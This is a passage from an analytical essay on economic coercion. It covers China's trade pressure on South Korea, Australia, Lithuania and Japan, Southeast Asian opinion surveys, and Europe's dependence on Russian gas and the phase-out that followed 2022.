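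Opinion, by contrast, moved towards China in 2026. In the yearly survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, 52 per cent of respondents said ASEAN should choose China if it had to align with one power, and 48 per cent chose the United States (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026, *The State of Southeast Asia*). The United States had led narrowly in 2025. The table gives percentages of respondents for the region and seven of its eleven states.

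| | Would choose China, 2025 | Would choose China, 2026 | Trust China, 2026 | Confident in US as security partner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 47.7 | 52.0 | 39.8 | 42.7 |
| Indonesia | 72.2 | 80.1 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Malaysia | 70.8 | 68.0 | 36.1 | 29.4 |
| Singapore | 47.1 | 66.3 | 36.6 | 20.4 |
| Thailand | 55.6 | 55.0 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| Vietnam | 26.5 | 40.8 | 27.2 | 46.2 |
| Cambodia | 43.0 | 39.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
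| Philippines | 13.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 55.4 |

More respondents trusted the United States (44.0 per cent) than China, so choosing China was little evidence of liking it. Japan was the most trusted power, at 65.6 per cent, but CFR's *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) points out that it can't provide as much defence support as China or the United States. Indonesians and Singaporeans had the least confidence in the United States as a security partner, and large majorities of both chose China despite having little trust in it.

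Tariffs are a likely cause of the swing. Among respondents who expected relations with Washington to improve, 43.4 per cent said sanctions, tariffs and other trade measures could most worsen their view of the United States, up from 21.3 per cent in 2025. In Indonesia, American support for Israel worried more of this group than tariffs did. Joanne Lin, who coordinates the survey, also suggests in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* that respondents doubt the American commitment to international rules.

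Vietnam and Cambodia, the two countries most exposed to Chinese trade relative to GDP, both preferred the United States, and so did Myanmar, which does about 27 per cent of its trade with China. These figures come from Lin and colleagues, but they fit poorly with the researchers' view that countries with deep economic ties to China lean towards it.

The institute selected the survey's 2,008 respondents for their education, work and knowledge of ASEAN, and they answered online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. Most worked in business, government or research, and they are not a random sample of the public or even of officials. Every country counts equally in the average, so the 67 Timorese respondents count as much as the 236 Indonesians. Timor-Leste first entered the average in 2026, and without it China's share would have been 51.4 per cent. The question also forces a choice that few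 respondents want to make, since only 6.3 per cent thought ASEAN had to pick a side. Cambodia's answers also show that opinion does not decide policy.

### Whether trade prevents balancing or keeps it quiet

Reliance on Chinese trade has not prevented governments that felt threatened by China from balancing against it. The Philippines and Vietnam both built up their arms, and the region's defence spending rose by 45 per cent between 2005 and 2014, though part of the increase was a recovery from the 1997 financial crisis.

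Trade may do more to explain why Southeast Asian states are often discreet about their security ties with the United States and their disputes with China. Malaysia has publicly denied letting American patrol aircraft fly from its territory, although American sources said it did. Brunei, Malaysia and Indonesia long said little about their maritime disputes with China. A wish to keep selling to China would explain this discretion, but so would fear of the Chinese navy. The Philippines has been the most outspoken, which fits either explanation, because its trade with China is much smaller relative to GDP than Vietnam's and it has a defence treaty with the United States.

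Keeping quiet leaves a state less prepared for a military crisis. When Goh wrote, Vietnam stayed out of the naval exercises and ship-servicing arrangements that Singapore and Malaysia shared with the United States. Its submarines may deter China on their own, but in a crisis its navy would have had little practice working with the one power strong enough to help.

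## Chinese trade pressure on South Korea, Australia and Lithuania

After delaying imports of Philippine bananas in 2012, China put much heavier pressure on South Korea, Australia and Lithuania, though it seldom admitted to punishing them. Some trade stopped in these cases, so we can examine what that cost and what each government did next. *Trade Impacts of Economic Coercion*, a 2024 paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, searches customs data for signs of such pressure. It looks for sudden falls in one country's sales of particular goods while other countries kept selling the same goods.

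### South Korea and the THAAD missile battery

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host an American THAAD battery, which shoots down ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. North Korea had tested a nuclear device that January, and South Korea insisted that the battery was meant only for North Korean missiles. China objected that the battery's radar could also reach deep into Chinese territory.

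Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, gave up a golf course for the site in February 2017. Chinese inspectors soon closed most of the roughly 100 Lotte Mart stores in China, usually citing fire safety. In March, Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea.

The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. South Korea's central bank estimated that the dispute reduced economic growth by 0.4 percentage points that year. But the economy still grew by about 3 per cent, and goods exports to China rose by about 14 per cent, partly because Chinese factories kept buying Korean memory chips. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* notes that a very broad range of South Korean industries were reported as victims. Some of them probably had other problems too. Hyundai's sales in China fell sharply, but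 it was also losing customers to cheaper Chinese cars.

South Korea kept the battery. Moon Jae-in, who became president in May 2017 after criticising the deployment, delayed the last four launchers but installed them in September, days after North Korea's largest nuclear test. On 30 October his foreign minister told parliament that South Korea was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defence network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. These became known as the "three noes". The next day South Korea and China agreed to restore normal relations, and many of the Korean firms' difficulties gradually eased, though Lotte had already decided to sell its stores.

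Observers still dispute whether the three noes were a real concession, since South Korea had no firm plans to do any of the three things. They were at least a public statement about its future alliances, made while China was hurting its businesses. China could not get the battery removed, but it did get assurances about further steps, which fits Ross's point that deterring a state is easier than compelling it. The assurances did not last long. Yoon Suk Yeol, who became president in 2022, held that the three noes were not a binding promise, and his government began regular military exercises with the United States and Japan.

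### Australia's barley, wine and coal

In April 2020 Australia's government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. According to The Strategist's *Why China's coercion of Australia failed*, China was already angry about Australia's law against foreign interference, its limits on Chinese investment and its exclusion of the Chinese firm Huawei from 5G networks.

The next month China put tariffs of 80.5 per cent on Australian barley. By the end of the year it had also put duties on wine and blocked or discouraged purchases of coal, cotton, copper ore, timber, lobster and some beef. Together these restrictions covered about 15 per cent of Australia's goods exports to China, or 6 per cent of its goods exports to the world. The barley tariffs may not have been purely political. The China Story's *Economic Power and Vulnerability in Sino-Australian Relations* points out that China had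 opened the investigation behind them in 2018, apparently in reply to Australian duties on Chinese products. But so many measures in so few months seem unlikely to have been just a series of ordinary trade disputes.

The Canberra Times' *Impact of China sanctions limited* reports that yearly sales of the targeted goods to China fell from about A$25 billion in 2019, or 1.3 per cent of GDP, to about A$5 billion. Australian exporters then sold much of what China had refused to other countries, so the net loss was far smaller, and economists disagree about its size:

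- Wickes, Adams and Brown (2021), in *Economic Coercion by China*, estimated that Australia gave up A$6.6 billion in export revenue between July 2020 and February 2021, nearly half of it from coal.
- The Productivity Commission, a government research body, modelled the effect in 2023 and found a fall of just 0.2 per cent in total exports. As Rajah of the Lowy Institute reports, it put the loss of GDP at less than a hundredth of a percentage point.
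- If one assumes that Australia would otherwise have kept its share of Chinese imports, the loss in 2022 comes to very roughly A$11 billion after subtracting sales to new customers. That was under 2 per cent of the year's exports.

The commission's figure is so low partly because its model assumes that all markets have fully adjusted, as *Quantifying the impact of Chinese coercion on key Australian commodity exports* (Institute for International Trade, 2023) explains. Like Hirschman's gain from trade, the figure therefore leaves out the first, worst years. It doesn't reflect the hardship of a lobster fisher who lost a season's income. Still, a rich country could bear even the largest estimated loss.

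Australia kept the interference law and the Huawei ban. In September 2021 it joined AUKUS, a pact under which the United States and Britain are to help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Joining was both internal and external balancing. China's trade measures did not stop Australia from joining, and they probably did not cause it to join either, because Australia was already worried about the Chinese navy before the measures began.

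The pressure eased after the Labor Party won the May 2022 election. The new government kept AUKUS but criticised China less in public, and it suspended Australia's World Trade Organization (WTO) complaints over barley and wine while China reviewed the duties. China started buying Australian coal again in early 2023. It removed the barley tariffs that August, the wine duties in March 2024 and the last major ban, on lobster, in December 2024.

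### Lithuania and the Taiwanese office

In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius. Other European Union members name such offices after Taiwan's capital, Taipei, which avoids suggesting that Taiwan is a country.

China cut its diplomatic representation in Lithuania. In early December, Lithuania disappeared from China's customs system, so importers could not clear Lithuanian goods. It reappeared a few days later, but the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, reports that Lithuania's exports to China that month were 91.4 per cent lower than a year earlier. From February 2022, China also formally banned Lithuanian beef, dairy products, alcohol, logs and peat, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS610*.

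China bought only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports before the dispute, according to Andrijauskas's *An Analysis of China's Economic Coercion Against Lithuania*. But China also pressed multinational companies, many of them German, to stop using Lithuanian parts. CSIS's *China's Economic Coercion* explains that this removed one way for Lithuanian exporters to avoid the block. Lithuania's laser makers, who sent 30 per cent of their exports to China, could otherwise have moved their production for China to subsidiaries in other EU countries. China was in effect using Germany's dependence on the Chinese market against Lithuania, an exposure that Lithuania's own trade shares don't show.

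The OECD found that Lithuania's exports to China had fallen to 0.17 per cent of their 2019 level by January 2022 and then recovered to about a quarter of it. Hyndle-Hussein (2026), in *Lithuania*, reports that they had reached about €208 million by 2024, compared with a peak of around €300 million in 2020, but that food producers were still shut out. A later OECD study, *Lithuania's trade dependencies*, used data on more than 5,000 products and attributed the limited damage to the country's low dependence on China and its varied exports. This finding supports Hirschman's rule for small states.

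The office kept its name, and the EU took China to the WTO in January 2022. LRT's *EU once again asks to suspend WTO case over China's trade* (2025) reports that the EU twice had the case suspended because the European Commission's lawyers found it hard to prove that China had imposed the restrictions. China benefited here from having used informal measures. On 1 December 2025 the EU dropped the case, stating that the relevant trade had resumed (Kanth (2025), in *WTO*). Lithuania did not object, but its foreign ministry pointed out that China still restricted five categories of Lithuanian exports and two Lithuanian banks, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. The dispute also helped the EU agree on its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law adopted in 2023 to counter such pressure.

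By then many Lithuanians thought the policy had been a mistake. In February 2026 the prime minister, Inga Ruginienė, said that Lithuania had "jumped in front of a train and lost" (LRT's *Lithuanian PM says Vilnius ‘jumped in front of a train’* (2026)). She blamed the failure to coordinate with the EU and the United States, rather than the decision to have an office. Taiwanese investment had also been disappointing. It rose from €0.53 million in 2021 to only €7.21 million in 2024, although Taiwan had announced a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit fund for the region.

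In September 2026 Lithuania's foreign ministry asked Taiwan to rename the office in Vilnius by 1 October and offered an investment agreement and tax talks in return (Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office* (2026)). Taiwan refused. The president's chief foreign policy adviser said that Lithuania wanted to correct its own mistake and was not acting on China's demands (Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name* (2026)). The former prime minister Ingrida Šimonytė, whose government had approved the name, warned that Lithuania could invite more pressure if it seemed easy to pressure (Daily Baltic's *Šimonytė says Taiwan office dispute brings Lithuania no benefit* (2026)).

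If the name changes, China will after five years have got most of what it wanted. Disappointment with Taiwan and the lack of normal diplomatic relations with China seem at least as important a reason as lost trade. Lithuania held out when its losses were worst and moved towards China after most of the trade had come back. The concession would not affect Lithuania's defence, since the country remains in NATO and has been rearming quickly against Russia.

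### Why coal and barley were weak instruments

China mostly restricted imports of goods that it could easily buy elsewhere. Rajah argues that this kept the damage small, because a good with other suppliers usually has other buyers too. When Chinese steel mills stop buying Australian coal, they have to buy another country's coal. That country then has less left for its old customers, who turn to Australia. Everyone pays somewhat more for transport, but Australia still sells its coal.

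Laurenceson (2021), in *Australia's luck in handling Chinese trade coercion*, credits this reshuffling of world markets, not Australia's friends. The United States and other partners quickly took over the premium Chinese markets that Australian producers had lost. Japan, however, became a large buyer of diverted goods. Its purchases of Australian barley rose by 85 per cent in 2022 and another 30 per cent in 2023, according to The Strategist's *China is back as Australia's dominant export market*.

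Finding other buyers was harder for some products. Bottled wine sells partly on brand and taste, and few people outside China would pay Chinese prices for live rock lobster. *Australia's response to Chinese coercion* (Institute for International Trade, 2022) notes that rough timber also had few other markets. The OECD found that Australian goods diverted from China pushed down prices elsewhere, so even exporters who found buyers could lose money. High commodity prices hid some of these losses.

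Tourism was a better means of putting pressure on South Korea. A hotel in Seoul cannot move its rooms to another market or save unsold nights for next year. Chinese tourists could go to Thailand instead with little loss to China, and the government could redirect them simply by telling travel agencies to do so. Lotte's stores were vulnerable for a different reason, since they were in China and Lotte could not move them.

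China did not restrict the imports it needed most. It never restricted iron ore from Australia, even though this was Australia's biggest export, because Chinese steelmakers had no comparable source. It also left Korean memory chips unrestricted for the same reason. Sweden's iron ore had given it similar protection in its wartime trade with Germany.

Lawfare offers another explanation for the weak results. China's leaders often leave informal punishment to local governments, some of which would rather protect their own business ties. This would matter most where the target had many investments in China, as South Korea did. It explains less about Australian coal and barley, which China could stop at its ports.

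### Public anger at China

South Koreans' and Australians' views of China worsened sharply during the period of pressure. In surveys by the US-based Pew Research Center, the share of South Koreans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 37 per cent in 2015 to 61 per cent in 2017. *More Harm than Good* (Mitchum, 2021) argues that the THAAD sanctions backfired.

The Lowy Institute asks Australians each year whether China is more of an economic partner or a security threat. The share choosing "threat" was 12 per cent in 2018, 41 per cent in March 2020 and 63 per cent a year later. The trade measures began in May 2020, so more than half of the rise came before them. Covid-19 may explain some of the rest, since it damaged China's image even in countries that China had not punished. By 2025, after China had lifted the measures, the share had fallen to 47 per cent.

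Lithuanians were more inclined than Australians and South Koreans to blame their own government. In a February 2024 survey that Hyndle-Hussein cites, 63.3 per cent thought Lithuania should not interfere in China's internal affairs. Nearly half thought it should not criticise China's policies, because the Chinese market mattered more to its economy than Taiwan's. Australians and South Koreans could see the Chinese measures as an attack on their security policy, whereas many Lithuanian voters had never wanted a dispute over the name of Taiwan's office.

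### Rare earths and the pressure on Japan

China has since relied more on goods that only it can supply in quantity. Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, jet engines and electronics, and China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Some car factories in Europe, Japan and America stopped work within weeks because they had no magnets. China announced wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which the United States cut tariffs and postponed some of its own export restrictions. China won more from the United States this way than it had from Australia by restricting wine imports, but the American concessions were about trade and did not limit any alliance.

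China may have tried something similar in 2010, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near islands that both countries claim. Japan normally took about half of China's rare earth exports, but by the OECD's figures it received only 18 per cent in October and 11 per cent in November. Japan had released the captain on 24 September, before the fall appears in the monthly data, so a shortage can hardly have forced the release, although fear of one might have. The episode is still often described as a success for China.

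China's current dispute with Japan is a harder test of trade pressure. On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to use force. China warned its tourists not to visit Japan, reimposed a ban on Japanese seafood and, in January 2026, restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses. It did not list the goods (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*).

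China's export controls have sharply reduced Japan's imports of some materials. Japan imported 18 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier, and shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxide had almost stopped (Johnson and Yoshida (2026), in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*). Twelve Japanese experts, including former senior officials, warned in November that Japan may have to ration rare earths among companies and industries if the controls continue, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported (유 (2026), in *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태*).

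A year later Takaichi's government had not given way. It reportedly asked the United States to help get the controls eased. It also expanded recycling and joined a pledge by the G7 group of rich democracies to rely less on single suppliers of rare earths by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Of the Japanese companies surveyed in October, 49 per cent planned to keep their operations in China as they were, up from 39 per cent a year before. So Japan may remain exposed to other kinds of pressure even if it finds new sources of minerals.

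The controls on Japan could also limit its capacity to balance against China. China says they are meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and its acquisition of nuclear weapons (Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026)). Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that the stalled exports are mainly goods related to the defence industry. Manufacturers need these materials for jet engines and guided missiles, so a shortage could slow Japan's rearmament even if its government remains determined to rearm. In Hirschman's terms, China would be denying Japan the supply effect of trade, whether or not it gained influence over Japan.

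### Whether visible failures hide successes

Counting only the countries that China punished may make the pressure look weaker than it is. Suppose 100 governments want to do something that would anger China. Eighty hold back because they fear for their trade, and 20 go ahead. China punishes the 20, and two of them back down. Someone who studied only the punishments would conclude that pressure works one time in ten, although it changed 82 of the 100 decisions. The 20 would also be unusual, because governments that have a strong ally or little to lose are the most likely to take the risk.

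The OECD accepts part of this argument, noting that a threat that succeeds leaves no measures to observe and that other countries may learn from a punishment to avoid the same offence. *Just Do It* (2024) goes further and treats this lesson as one purpose of Chinese sanctions. China seldom admits that a measure is a sanction, so it cannot easily threaten one in advance. Instead, it imposes the measure and lets other governments infer the threat. If so, punishing Australia might have been worthwhile for China even though Australia did not give in.

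It is difficult to show that fear of Chinese trade retaliation has stopped a government from acting. No other EU member has copied the name of the Taiwanese office in Vilnius, but this is weak evidence because they were all using "Taipei" long before China punished Lithuania. Better evidence would be a plan that a government wanted and then dropped. Yoon's promise in his 2022 election campaign to buy another THAAD battery for South Korea may be an example, since he left it out of his programme once he took office. Fear of a repeat of China's 2017 retaliation is a plausible reason, but so are the cost and the opposition of people living near possible sites.

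The argument that trade dependence restrains weaker states is also stronger for public criticism than for military balancing. A government can drop a critical speech without anyone knowing, but outsiders can see whether it buys submarines or opens its bases. Australia, Japan, the Philippines and Vietnam have all armed while trading heavily with China, though they might have armed more without that trade. South Korea, Australia and Japan also have defence treaties with the United States, and Lithuania is in NATO, so these cases are a poor guide to how Chinese pressure would affect a state that had to face China alone.

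## Europe's dependence on Russian gas before and after 2022

Before 2022, most of the gas that Russia sold to Europe came by pipeline. Australia could ship its coal and barley to other buyers when China refused them, but pipeline gas can't be redirected to places the pipeline doesn't reach, so a threat to stop it should have been unusually powerful.

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports. It provided about 40 per cent of Italy's and, by the Hungarian government's count, 85 per cent of Hungary's. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) puts the figure for Germany at 55 per cent.

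### Pipelines, storage and the case for mutual dependence

The main alternative to pipeline gas is liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is cooled into a liquid and shipped in tankers. The buyer needs a terminal to turn it back into gas, and Germany did not have one. Storage gave only temporary protection, because Germany's full stores hold roughly a quarter of a year's supply and Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer. Switching to another fuel is also slow, since a household cannot burn oil in a gas boiler and a glassmaker needs time to convert a furnace. Gas was therefore the kind of good that Hirschman thought gave a supplier the most influence.

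In January 2009, during a dispute with Ukraine over prices and debts, Russia halted all gas deliveries through Ukraine for about two weeks. Bulgaria and Slovakia had to ration gas to their factories.

Supporters of the trade thought that Russia depended on it too and would therefore avoid any conflict that put its best market at risk. The pipelines from western Siberia led to Europe, and Russia's pipeline to China drew on different fields, so Russia could not sell the same gas elsewhere. West Germany had bought Soviet gas since 1973, and deliveries had continued through the worst crises of the later Cold War.

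They were right that Russia had a lot to lose. In 2023 Gazprom, the state-controlled company that exports the gas, reported its first annual loss since 1999. But the prospect of such losses did not keep Russia from invading Ukraine. Russia earned much more from oil than from gas, and its government was willing to accept large losses to control Ukraine. Hirschman recognised in his later work that trade figures don't show how much a government is willing to lose.

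### Crimea, Nord Stream 2 and German industry

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the EU at first did little more than freeze some people's assets and ban them from travelling. That July, after a missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed forces brought down a Malaysian airliner, the EU restricted lending to Russian state banks, banned arms sales and stopped exports of technology for some oil projects. It left the gas industry alone, which suggests that dependence on Russian gas influenced the choice of sanctions.

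Dependence did not reliably predict which governments wanted to be lenient, though. Lithuania bought all its gas from Russia at the time and Poland more than half, yet both pressed for tougher measures. Britain bought very little Russian gas but was reluctant to close London's financial markets to Russians. Lithuania and Poland had more reason to fear a Russian attack, which seems to have mattered more to them than the gas.

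German firms that traded with Russia lobbied against the sanctions, but Chancellor Angela Merkel supported them anyway, and Germany's main industry federation accepted her decision. Businesses were more successful in protecting the gas trade. In 2015 Gazprom and five European companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. That September the German chemical company BASF gave Gazprom a gas trading and storage business in exchange for shares in Siberian gas fields. The deal put Germany's largest gas storage site, at Rehden, under Gazprom's control.

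Poland and Ukraine objected that Nord Stream 2 would let Russia cut them off without losing its customers further west. Angela Merkel's German government for years called it a commercial project. Gerhard Schröder, her predecessor as chancellor, worked for the pipeline companies. In a book cited by Moll and colleagues, the journalists Reinhard Bingener and Markus Wehner attribute Germany's dependence to lobbying, naivety and corruption.

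It is hard to tell whether gas made German policy friendlier to Russia or friendly policy led Germany to buy more gas. Russia's share of German supplies grew after 2014, partly because Dutch gas fields were running down. Germany was also closing its nuclear power stations and wanted cheap fuel. As in Taiwan before 1993, the friendlier policy came before much of the trade, and the gas companies then had more business to protect.

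### How Russia cut the supply

Russia began to hold back gas before it invaded Ukraine. In the summer of 2021 Gazprom left its gas storage sites in Germany almost empty, and over the following months it withheld nearly 20 per cent of the usual pipeline flow to Europe. The price of gas rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to almost €150 that December. Some commentators attributed the shortage to technical or commercial causes, and few politicians treated it as a threat.

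On 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz stopped the approval of Nord Stream 2. The pipeline was complete but had never delivered any gas to customers. Most of the later steps were Russia's:

- On 31 March President Vladimir Putin decreed that European buyers must pay in roubles, contrary to their contracts.
- In late April Gazprom stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused.
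- In mid-June it cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main direct route to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity, and in late July to about 20 per cent.
- On 31 August it stopped the flow completely.
- On 26 September explosions wrecked both Nord Stream 1 pipelines and one of the two Nord Stream 2 pipelines. German prosecutors suspect a group of Ukrainians.

Moll and colleagues think that Russia was trying to divide the Europeans. It cut off some countries while offering to supply Germany through Nord Stream 2, but Germany refused. Once the gas had stopped, Russia could no longer threaten to cut Germany off, although it could still offer to resume supplies.

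### Predictions of collapse

In March 2022 Germany was debating whether to stop buying Russian gas. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What if?* that German output would fall by between 0.5 and 3 per cent if all energy imports from Russia ended at once, compared with a fall of 4.5 per cent in the first year of the pandemic.

The size of the loss depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other things can replace gas. If the elasticity is zero, a country with 20 per cent less gas produces 20 per cent less of everything. But because gas made up only about 1 per cent of German national spending, an elasticity of just 0.05 reduces the loss from 20 per cent to 2.7 per cent in a simple version of the model.

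Bachmann and colleagues also used a shortcut that does not require anyone to know the elasticity. If *s* is the share of national spending that goes on imported gas and *m* is the quantity imported, the change in national spending, after inflation, is roughly

½ (*s* before + *s* after) × ln(*m* after / *m* before).

When gas is hard to replace, its price rises sharply and the second share becomes large. If imports fall by 30 per cent and the share rises from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, the loss is about 1 per cent. The actual share rose from around 1 per cent to around 4 per cent.

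Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of an industry-funded institute warned that unemployment would rise by 2.5 to 3 million. Martin Brudermüller, BASF's chief executive, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Scholz sided with the pessimistic forecasts and called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models.

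The managers may have believed their warnings. A factory that makes ammonia from gas cannot make it from anything else, so its manager sees no substitute, even though the country can import ammonia. BASF did this itself when prices rose, making less at its main German site and more in its plants abroad. Moll and colleagues offer lobbying as the other explanation, since companies that used cheap gas had an interest in keeping it.

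### What happened to the German economy

According to figures available in 2023, Germany's GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, although it fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. This growth alone does not disprove the forecast, because the economy was still recovering from the pandemic and would have grown faster with Russian gas. But a 12 per cent loss would mean Germany had otherwise been on course to grow by about that much, which is implausible.

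In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll and Schularick assess a forecast they helped write. Their conclusion still seems sound, because the official statistics rule out the predictions of collapse by a wide margin. The statistics are less useful for distinguishing a loss of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

GDP greatly understates how much some people suffered. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by close to 20 per cent, though other industries declined only slightly. GDP also leaves out the harm to a country when its imports become more expensive. German workers' real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950. Expensive energy was one of several reasons German output shrank slightly in 2023 and 2024.

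The stoppage also came later than the one Bachmann and colleagues had considered, so Germany had bought Russian gas for five more months. Moll and colleagues calculated that an embargo at the end of March 2022 would have left German gas stores about 25 per cent full at the end of the next winter, instead of 65 per cent. They concluded that Germany could have managed and that its leaders had been more cautious than necessary, and they call the failure to impose sanctions sooner a "major missed opportunity". But nobody could have been sure of this in March, because the calculation uses the actual winter's gas consumption.

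### How Germany replaced the gas

From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian supplies equal to 41 per cent of its normal gas consumption. Extra imports from other countries equalled 33 per cent of normal consumption, and Germans used 20 per cent less gas than normal. Most of the surplus went into storage.

Norway provided almost half of the extra imports. Most of the rest was LNG, which came largely through terminals in Belgium, the Netherlands and France. Germany's first LNG terminal did not open until December 2022.

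In August 2022 Bachmann, Moll and several of the same economists estimated how much gas each group of users could save. The table compares their estimates with the actual savings, measured against average use in 2019–21.

| Users | Expected saving | Actual saving, July 2022–March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 16% | 17% |
| Power stations | 45% | 2% |
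| Total | 25% | 20% |

Power stations saved so little gas because many French nuclear reactors were out of action and a drought had reduced hydroelectric power. The unusually mild winter helped Europe, but German households saved gas even after adjusting for temperature. China also imported much less LNG than usual in 2022, which left more for Europe.

The German government announced a fund of up to €200 billion to protect households and firms, and took over Uniper, the country's largest gas importer. It designed its main subsidy so that people still had a reason to use less gas. Suppose a household used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rises from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state pays the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80 per cent of the old consumption, or €1,040, however much the household now uses. If the household cuts its use by a fifth, it saves €500.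 Under a simple price cap of 12 cents, it would save only €240.

Europe also outbid poorer countries for LNG. The price of gas briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, and sellers diverted cargoes to Europe from other markets. Pakistan could not buy enough LNG that summer and had long power cuts. A poor country facing the same stoppage as Germany would have had fewer ways to avoid the damage.

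### The legal phase-out

In May 2022 the European Commission published REPowerEU, a plan to end the EU's dependence on Russian energy by 2027, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *EU LNG and Pipeline Gas Import Ban* (2026) recounts. The law that bans Russian gas came into force on 3 February 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU moves to end Russian natural gas imports and prepare oil ban* (2026). The ban applies from these dates:

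| Type of contract | LNG | Pipeline gas |
|---|---|---|
| New, or changed in important ways since 17 June 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| Older, lasting less than a year | 25 April 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Older, long-term | 1 January 2027 | 30 September 2027 |

The Commission can delay the last date to 1 November 2027 if a country is having trouble filling its stores.

Russia still supplied 14 to 15 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2025–26, according to ACER (2026), the EU's agency for energy regulators. Imports from Russia rose in the first five months of 2026, by 7 per cent for pipeline gas and 11 per cent for LNG. Buyers were probably taking what they could before the ban, and a war in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for LNG from Qatar. Much of the LNG from Russia arrived in Spain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which had all given Ukraine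 weapons while continuing to buy Russian LNG.

### Hungary and Slovakia

Hungary and Slovakia voted against the phase-out law and challenged it in the EU's highest court. The cases were still undecided in November 2026, the Russian news agency Prime reported. In 2024 both countries still got roughly 70 to 80 per cent of their gas from Russia.

Both governments argued that landlocked countries find it harder and more expensive to change suppliers (Herczeg 2026, *A V4 az orosz energiaimport szabályainak enyhítését kéri az EU-tól*). This is partly true, since they have no LNG terminals and their existing pipelines were built around Russian supplies. But Czechia is also landlocked and bought nearly all its gas from Russia in 2021. It rented space in a Dutch LNG terminal and had largely stopped buying Russian gas by early 2023. Its border with Germany made this easier, but Hungary also has pipelines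 from Romania, Austria and Croatia's LNG terminal.

The price difference seems too small to explain their position. ACER found that gas has usually cost €1.50 to €3 more per megawatt-hour in eastern Europe than in western Europe. Even an extra €3 per megawatt-hour on all the gas Hungary uses would cost it less than €300 million a year, or little more than 0.1 per cent of its GDP. The gap could widen once Russian gas stops. Still, István Kapitány, Hungary's economy minister, said in December 2026 that changing suppliers would add only transport costs, because Hungary's contracts already follow the Dutch market price (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Hungary plans to end Russian gas imports by November 2027*, 2026).

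Changes of government are the best evidence that politics mattered more than dependence on Russian gas. Slovakia gave Ukraine an air defence system in April 2022 and 13 fighter aircraft in 2023, while it relied heavily on that gas. After Robert Fico became prime minister again in October 2023, he stopped military aid from the army's stocks, although Slovakia had not become more dependent.

Hungary eased its opposition to Ukraine after a change of government in 2026, although it was still importing about as much Russian gas as a year earlier. Under Viktor Orbán, it had signed a 15-year gas contract with Gazprom in 2021, refused to let weapons for Ukraine cross its border and repeatedly held up EU aid. His successor, Péter Magyar, lifted Hungary's veto on the next stage of Ukraine's talks on joining the EU.

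Magyar has not abandoned Russian energy quickly, however. His government wants to be ready to stop using Russian gas by November 2027, but it has set no date for oil, and he has promised to end all Russian energy use only by 2035 (Euronews' *Hungary says it is ready to ditch Russian gas by November 2027* (2026)). In October 2026, Hungary and Slovakia joined Czechia and Poland in asking Brussels for easier phase-out rules and more money, according to Euronews' *Visegrad Four urge Brussels to ease Russian energy phase-out rules* (2026). Geography and cost therefore affect how fast these countries can give up Russian energy, even if they do not determine which side a government takes.

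EU sanctions need every member's consent, so a supplier may be able to weaken them by influencing only one government. The EU avoided this problem by treating its ban on Russian gas as trade and energy law, which a large majority of members can pass.

### Gas and weapons for Ukraine

In January 2022 Germany offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets and would not let Estonia send it old East German howitzers. On 26 February, two days after Russia invaded, Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised Ukraine 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 anti-aircraft missiles, although Germany still depended on Russian gas and had no substitute ready.

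Moll and colleagues note that many people thought Germany supported Ukraine less firmly because it feared Russia would cut off its gas. This is plausible for the spring of 2022, but fear of war with a nuclear power also held Germany back. Fear for the gas supply cannot explain why Scholz refused to send Taurus cruise missiles for as long as he was chancellor, until May 2025, because Russia had already cut off Germany's gas in 2022.

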